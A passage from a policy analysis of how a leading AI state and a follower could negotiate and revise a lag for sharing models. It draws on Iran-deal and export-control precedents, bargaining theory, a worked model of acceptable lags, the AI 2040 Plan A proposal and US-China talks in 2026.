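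The parties therefore also limited research, by listing the types of centrifuge Iran could use. Paragraph 32 of the agreement, which Emptywheel (2016) reproduces, allowed Iran for ten years to do enrichment research with uranium on only four advanced types: the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8. Iran could run mechanical tests on no more than two single machines of each of seven types. It could not build or test any type the agreement did not specify unless the parties agreed, so it could not easily get around the limits by developing a new design.

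Other provisions ran by date, and the parties defined when the countdown started. The *Annex 5 Implementation Plan*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets "Adoption Day" at 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed the agreement, or earlier if all parties consented. It fell on 18 October 2015, according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*. Arent Fox's *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018) describes "Transition Day", when some further restrictions would end, as either eight years after Adoption Day or the day the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activity, whichever came first.

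Because the parties chose "earlier of", a good report from the inspectors could bring the day forward, but the lack of one could not delay it beyond 18 October 2023. This gave Iran a guaranteed date and a reason to cooperate. Under "later of", Iran would have had no guaranteed date, and the other side would have had the inspectors' conclusion before it gave anything up. Likewise, in an AI agreement that combined a date with a condition, such as the leader's defences being ready, only "earlier of" would guarantee the follower a date.

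Critics disliked the fixed dates because the restrictions would end whatever Iran did in the region. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), they argued that ending UN bans on arms sales after five years, and on developing nuclear-capable missiles within eight, would help Iran become a major regional power. The *JCPOA* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015) did provide for revision, with ministers meeting at least every two years to review progress and make decisions by consensus. Iran or the other parties could therefore block any tightening or loosening of the terms.

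Consensus protected the agreement's terms but could not stop parties from leaving. The United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president and imposed sanctions that removed most of the economic benefit for Iran. According to *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Iran announced that the agreement was over on 18 October 2025. The Security Council had been due to close the issue on that date, exactly ten years after Adoption Day. The date was clear enough that Iran could still use it seven years after the American withdrawal.

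The parallel with AI is weakest on verification. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and a plant with thousands of machines is difficult to move. Proving that a developer had no better model on some other computer would be much harder. A state that breaks a centrifuge limit still needs months to benefit, a delay that the Iran agreement's one-year target was meant to ensure, but a state that breaks a promise about a model it already holds may benefit immediately. The agreement also restricted the weaker side's own work, while a sharing schedule gives the weaker side older models.

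### Who revised the limits, and why

| Case | Unit | How progress affected it | Who could revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | MTOPS | Ordinary machines caught up | The President, with a report to Congress |
| Chips, from 2022 | None for the overall aim | Any lead could still be larger | The administration |
| Model weights | Training operations | Better algorithms would have weakened it | BIS, or anyone who published a larger open model |
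| Rolling threshold | Percentage of China's best mass-produced chip | Would rise with Chinese production | Commerce and intelligence officials, every year |
| H200 | A named chip | The chip fell further behind the frontier | The President and BIS |
| Iran | Machines, named types and years | New types stayed forbidden | All parties, by consensus |

Limits written as absolute numbers went out of date fastest. This happened in supercomputing and will probably happen soon in remote access to AI chips. The capability thresholds proposed for AI models would have the same problem if the parties wrote them as fixed scores. A limit defined relative to something that changes, such as the best open model or the best Chinese chip, should last longer. However, the Diffusion rule was never enforced and the SCALE Act has not become law, so none of these cases shows a self-adjusting limit in operation or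 provides evidence that a fixed-gap rule would adjust smoothly.

Evidence influenced the supercomputer limits more than the other cases, because officials commissioned studies and auditors checked them. But successive administrations raised the limit without supplying the full analysis the law required. Commercial and diplomatic pressure seems to have mattered more in the decisions on the Diffusion rule and the H200, and a change of president was the main reason American participation in the Iran agreement ended. A technical formula for the lag would face the same pressures, particularly if one side could suspend it alone.

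The United States could reverse its chip policy fairly easily, because each decision mainly affected future shipments. The chips already in China will also age and eventually fail. A leader can't recall a model it has shared, so it has more reason than a chip exporter to settle before the first delivery how the terms can be revised.

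## How the length of the lag could be negotiated

Before two states can write terms for revising a lag, they need a lag that both would accept, and there may not be one. The follower gains nothing from a lag longer than the one it would have without sharing, and it will refuse a lag that leaves a larger capability gap than it can tolerate. The leader wants enough time to repair its own networks before the follower gets each model, and a lag long enough to keep a lead of a certain size.

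### The range of acceptable lags

Let $U$ be the unaided lag, $D$ the time the leader's defenders need, $g_F$ the largest gap the follower can tolerate and $g_L$ the smallest lead the leader will settle for. At a steady pace $r$, a gap of $g$ corresponds to a lag of $g/r$, so both sides can accept a lag $L$ only if

$$\max\left(D, \frac{g_L}{r}\right) \le L \le \min\left(U, \frac{g_F}{r}\right)$$

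Suppose the unaided lag is 7 months, the follower can tolerate a gap of 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the leader wants a lead of at least 8 points, and the leader's defenders need 6 months. Only the first number, which is Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models, resembles a measurement.

| Pace, in ECI points a year | Shortest lag the leader accepts | Longest lag the follower accepts | Lags acceptable to both |
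|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 months | 7 months | None |
| 15 | 6.4 months | 7 months | 6.4 to 7 months |
| 16 | 6 months | 7 months | 6 to 7 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months only |
| 30 | 6 months | 4 months | None |

At 15 points a year, roughly the pace since late 2024, the range of lags that would suit both sides is only about 18 days wide. At 30 points a year, the follower can't accept more than four months, but the leader's defenders still need six months. If the whole frontier sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR estimated for Anthropic, the pace would be about 28 points a year and no lag would suit both sides.

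Slow progress also prevents a deal. At 12 points a year, a follower that is seven months behind trails by only 7 points, so the leader doesn't have the 8-point lead it wants and can't get it from a sharing schedule. In general, an acceptable lag exists only if the defenders need no longer than the unaided lag, the leader's minimum lead is no larger than the follower's limit, and

$$\frac{g_L}{U} \le r \le \frac{g_F}{D}$$

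In the example, the pace has to be between 13.7 and 20 points a year.

These results assume the unaided lag stays at seven months when the pace changes, but it may not. If most new ideas are public, doubling the pace to 30 points a year could halve the unaided lag to 3.5 months. The follower would then trail by just under 9 points without any agreement, which is within both sides' limits. The leader's defenders would have too little time, but a sharing schedule couldn't give them more. If the leader instead kept its discoveries secret and the unaided lag grew to 12 months, the range at 15 points a year would widen to between 6.4 and 8 months. No lag would be acceptable at 30 points a year even then, because the upper limit on the pace depends only on the follower's tolerance and the leader's defences. Cutting the defence time from six months to three would allow a deal at that pace, with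 a lag of between 3.2 and 4 months. A leader that wanted an agreement to survive an acceleration would therefore benefit from spending money to patch software faster at its hospitals and power companies.

The follower might also accept a gap above its 10-point limit. If progress ran at 30 points a year, it would trail by 17.5 points without a deal and by 15 with a six-month lag, so the deal would still leave it better off. But if 10 points is where the follower would start to consider sabotaging the leader's data centres, a 15-point gap would not remove that danger, and the leader would get little in return for sharing its models.

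### What each side has reason to hide

The table assumes that both sides know all these numbers. In practice, each would have to estimate some of them from what its rival told it. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that states know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have reasons to misrepresent what they know.

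The leader knows its own pace best. Suppose the true pace is 20 points a year, so that only a six-month lag would work. If the leader convinces the follower that the pace is 15, the follower will accept seven months and expect a gap of just under 9 points. The actual gap will be almost 12, which is more than the follower can tolerate. But a leader might also exaggerate its pace, because a follower that expects to fall far behind has more reason to sign. The follower therefore can't tell from the leader's interests alone whether the claimed pace is too low or too high.

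The follower has a reason to understate its unaided lag. If it is seven months behind but claims to be 6.5, the range at 15 points a year shrinks to between 6.4 and 6.5 months, and the follower may get its models a couple of weeks earlier. If it claims six months and the leader believes it, the leader will wrongly conclude that no deal is possible. The leader could make the same mistake by overstating how long its defences take.

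Some of these claims are easier to prove than others. A follower can prove it is at least as capable as a given model by releasing that model for anyone to test, though it may have a better one in its laboratory. The leader can prove its pace only by letting someone examine models it hasn't released. Its defence time is also hard to check, because much of the delay happens in thousands of separate organisations.

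### Promises that a stronger leader could break

Even if both sides knew everything, a deal might fail because neither could trust the other to honour it later. This commitment problem, another of Fearon's explanations for war, is most severe when power is shifting.

Suppose that two states divide an income of 100 in each of two years. A war in either year gives the winner all the income from then on and costs each side 10. One state is in decline: it has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect

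$$0.7 \times 200 - 10 = 130$$

If the declining state waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole 100 this year and will offer only 20 next year, because that is all the declining state could then expect from fighting. The total of 120 is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks. A split of 140 to 60 over the two years would have been better for both, since the rival can expect only 50 from a war this year. The rival would gladly promise that split, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 60%, it could still get 50 in the second year, and the two sides could keep the peace.

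In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause many bargaining failures, including some that seem to have other causes. Bargaining is more likely to fail when the shift is fast and is large compared with what the two sides save by not fighting. A rising state can compensate a declining one for a small loss of power each year, but perhaps not for the same total loss all at once.

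When AI progress accelerates, the follower's position weakens relative to the leader's. A leader that is 8 points ahead might sincerely promise to shorten the lag if progress speeds up, but once it is 30 points ahead, it has much less to fear from breaking that promise. A follower that foresees this may sabotage the leader's data centres while it still can, instead of signing an agreement. Steady progress is less dangerous because neither side expects its position to be much worse in a year.

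The models also change the balance of power. In a 1996 paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon studied cases like territory, where each concession makes the other side stronger in the next round of talks. If strength rises smoothly with each piece of land, states can avoid war through a series of small concessions, although one of them may gradually lose a great deal. A single piece that shifts power sharply, such as a hill overlooking the capital, is much harder to bargain over.

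Most AI models are probably more like ordinary land, because each one the leader hands over helps the follower a little, and each month of delay helps the leader a little. A model that could reliably break into the leader's networks would be like the hill. Frequent handovers of slightly better models would reduce the problem, but they wouldn't remove it if that ability appeared suddenly in one model.

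### What the follower gives up

Stafford and Trager propose a bargain in which the follower gives up a dangerous line of research in return for other discoveries. This addresses the commitment problem without an outside enforcer, because the follower can still threaten to resume racing. The bargain also produces gains for the two sides to divide. They avoid the expense of making the same discoveries twice, and their knowledge can be expected to grow as fast as if they had worked separately. The follower also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, because the leader has already tried out what it shares.

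Whether the leader and a follower can make a deal depends on the gap between them and on what is at stake. When small, near-term advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a follower that is far enough behind to stay out of the race. When those advances are worth more and the prize for coming first is large, the leader will make a deal only with a follower close enough to threaten it. A deal is also hard to reach with a follower that is almost level, presumably because it has a good chance of winning and older discoveries are poor compensation for giving that up.

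Under a fixed lag, unlike in that bargain, faster progress widens the capability gap. This weakens the follower's threat to re-enter the race, which made the agreement self-enforcing, just when the leader has most to gain from leaving. The follower would also lose some of its ability to restart if it gave up research, since its engineers would move to other work. The shared models might help it rebuild, but only if it had enough chips to use them.

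Stafford and Trager examine the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under the treaty, states forgo nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager credit civilian assistance with helping to persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine not to develop or keep nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that alliances mattered too, and that some critics think the assistance helped spread weapons technology.

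The critics' worry is greater for AI because a single model can write business software, find flaws in a power grid and help to train its successor, whereas a power station and a bomb are different objects even if they share some technology. The follower could promise not to train frontier models and then use an older model from the leader to train them. To prevent this, the parties would have to monitor the follower's large computing clusters as well as the leader's unreleased models.

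Stafford and Trager find that bargains can still work when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They point out that hiding a discovery usually costs a leader money, because it has to keep the discovery out of its commercial products. This cost is less reassuring when AI does research, because a leader can benefit from a secret model by using it to build the next one.

### Bargaining over the pace as well

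The parties can also limit the gap by slowing progress. If both sides in the worked example agreed to hold frontier progress to 20 points a year, a six-month lag would remain acceptable to them indefinitely.

The leader would lose progress by slowing down, and it would want the follower to accept a limit too, because the follower could otherwise use the slowdown to catch up. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of a plan for such limits, shows how differences in pace compound in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would increase about ninefold in ten years. An agreement that limited only one side's pace would therefore be hard to sustain.

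In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research foundation, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of what they think governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. The proposal combines slower research with more transparency from laboratories and would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

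In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 describes how the two governments would begin by pausing the training of new models. Training would resume under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. In this report's terms, this would set the lag for research close to zero and slow the pace. A shared ceiling would limit models' capabilities, and Alexander writes that both countries would raise it at the same time and by the same amount. The countries would also try to make publicly released models bad at AI research, to keep automated research from accelerating out of control.

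The ceiling depends on controlling computing power. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country secretly used the other 1.5% for the most dangerous work possible, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Alexander therefore sees the agreement as a way to gain ten or twenty years. After that, hidden projects could catch up, or better chips and algorithms could let small laboratories train dangerous models.

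Open research may undermine the slowdown. In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers who could publish freely would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that the plan includes serious attempts to slow work on algorithms, and that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If the first reader is right, the parties would lose control of the pace, because limits on large data centres wouldn't stop anyone from using the new method.

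Washington may also reject the terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, the concessions the United States is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Better inspections cannot solve this, because checking that a country is complying with a deal does not make the deal worth accepting. The formula for acceptable lags leads to the same conclusion. If the leader's minimum lead is larger than the largest lead the follower will accept, no lag will satisfy both at any pace of progress, however good the monitoring is.

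Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China would want the agreement. The critic puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and isn't sure whether it will grow, or whether China's leaders would think it dangerous if it did. China leads in many other technologies, including batteries and industrial robots. One of the plan's authors replied that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind is generally more eager for one.

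The reply explains why at least one side should be interested at any given time, but an agreement needs both. Friedman objects that the side in front has too little reason to sign, and its rival's interest doesn't answer that objection. A better answer is that the leader may also be afraid, either of its own AI systems or of what a losing rival might do. Alexander adds that advanced AI could create enough wealth to satisfy everyone, which would make the size of the lead less important. That is true of income but less true of military security, because an advantage for one side endangers the other.

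According to Friedman, the plan's individual authors put the chance that it happens at 3% to 15%, and they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### Terms that could keep a deal alive

Suppose the parties in the worked example sign an agreement when the pace is 15 points a year. They choose a lag of 6.5 months, which gives a gap of about 8 points. Over the next 12 months, the pace rises steadily to 30 points a year. How this affects the lag and the gap depends on the agreement's terms.

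| Terms | Lag after 12 months | Gap after 12 months | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag fixed until a yearly review | 6.5 months | 14 points | The follower's 10 points |
| Lag shortens automatically to hold the gap at 10 points | 4.4 months | 10 points | The leader's six months for defence |
| The same, but the lag never falls below six months | 6 months | 13 points | The follower's 10 points |
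| Six-month lag, with the pace limited to 20 points a year | 6 months | 10 points | None |

With a fixed lag, the capability gap passes 10 points after six months, so a yearly review comes too late. A review every six months would come just in time, but by then the pace of progress would be 22.5 points a year. If it stayed there, no lag would suit both sides, and the negotiators could reach an agreement only if they could also discuss the pace.

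What happens when a review ends without agreement may matter more than how often reviews happen. If the old lag continues, a leader whose advantage is growing can refuse every change. The follower would do better with a clause that shortened the lag by a month whenever the parties failed to agree, because the leader would then need a new deal more than the follower did. The leader would want a minimum lag so that the follower couldn't keep gaining by blocking every proposal.

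Automatic shortening avoids this argument only briefly. In the example, the lag starts to fall after six months, and a month later it reaches the defenders' minimum, which is a lag of six months. From then on, the leader must either share models before its networks are ready or break the agreement. A limit on the pace would prevent that, provided the leader accepted the limit before knowing how much it would lose. The limit would be easier to negotiate while both sides thought fast progress was unlikely.

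A suspension clause would let one side stop sharing for a limited time without ending the agreement, for instance if a new model revealed a serious flaw in its power grid. In Stafford and Trager's basic bargain, a single breach ends the deal permanently. That is a strong deterrent when both sides can see everything, but a harsh response to an honest mistake or a false alarm. However, if a leader progressing at 30 points a year stopped sharing for three months and kept developing, the gap would grow by 7.5 points. The parties could prevent this by requiring the leader to stop training new models during the suspension, or by allowing the follower to restart the research it had given up.

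Suspensions can also become permanent. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Tensions over Ukraine led to its suspension in 2023, and it was still suspended when it expired in 2026.

Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. The leader can't take back a model's weights once it has shared them, but it could combine sharing with a concession that it can reverse. For example, it could also relax export controls on chips, then stop future shipments if the follower broke the agreement. A withdrawal period would give the follower some protection, because the leader would have to keep sharing for a time after announcing that it would leave. That period would need to be at least as long as the follower's research teams would take to restart their work.

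Plan A uses a much stronger deterrent. Each country would put some of its data centres where the other could destroy them if the agreement failed, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Friedman warns that this could encourage a country to strike first during a crisis or a false alarm. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous acceleration in AI had begun. A country might also destroy its rival's computers for an unrelated reason, such as being less dependent on AI than its rival.

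Most of these terms would require third-party measurement, and a neutral inspector could keep the detailed test results secret. But the lag itself might reveal what the inspector had learned. A follower that knew the rule held the gap at 10 points could calculate from an announced lag of six months that the leader was progressing at 20 points a year. The inspector could disclose less by choosing from a few standard lags, such as six, nine and 12 months, but the real gap would then vary more. As Friedman points out, the parties would also have to trust the inspector's methods, the initial declarations of computing power and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying.

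Someone must also decide how to settle disagreements about measurements. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how AI models might keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents shout and bargain until they settle it. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by threats, and compares the plan unfavourably with the World Trade Organization's formal dispute procedure. The author who responded said the team had debated how much structure to include, but thought openness and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement even if governments had to handle each case as it arose.

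That may be enough for a dispute over one research method. A sharing schedule would produce the same dispute at every handover, and a few months spent settling it could be as long as the lag itself. The parties could name a panel in advance and apply the shorter of the two proposed lags until the panel ruled, or the longer one if they were more worried about sharing something dangerous. The critic doubts that the United States and China would accept the same procedure, since each would object to any body that might outvote it.

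No clause can bind a future government completely. Formal American treaties need the Senate's consent, and Friedman also lists the courts, the private ownership of laboratories and Congress's control of spending as obstacles to any promise a president makes. He therefore wants domestic laws that would survive a change of leadership. Such laws would take longer to pass, which is a problem if the range of acceptable lags is shrinking. In the example, the pace of progress exceeds 20 points a year only four months after the parties sign.

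### Where talks between the United States and China stand

At the end of November 2026, the US and Chinese governments were talking about AI risks but not about sharing models. In September, they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two sides' announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither announcement mentions access to models or a limit on the pace of progress.

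Even the incident channel needs many of the same arrangements as a sharing agreement would. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. The incidents might include an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Experts VOA consulted did not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation, and Trump had made clear that he didn't want to share the American lead.

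Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. In Stafford and Trager's model, such a gap would be too small for a bargain. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. If each government bases its negotiating position on a different gap, they may disagree about which of them needs a deal.

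Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). This is the item closest to what a sharing agreement would need, because using the same tests would give the two countries' laboratories a common basis for measuring a gap. However, agreeing on a test is much easier than letting a rival run it on a secret model.

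Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance or defined which military actions are covered. Bessent also insisted that American laboratories must keep their advantage.

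Trump's own position is unclear. In a speech in Shenzhen, he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi but did not say when negotiations on them would begin. He said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. He argued for selling them because China would otherwise make its own, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. The same argument could justify sharing older AI models, but Trump has not applied it to them.

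The measures agreed so far resemble the modest steps Friedman favours, such as crisis hotlines, common tests for catastrophic abilities and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. His list also includes conditional relief from export controls, but the United States had just tightened its rules on chips in foreign data centres. Chips and export controls remained in dispute after Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
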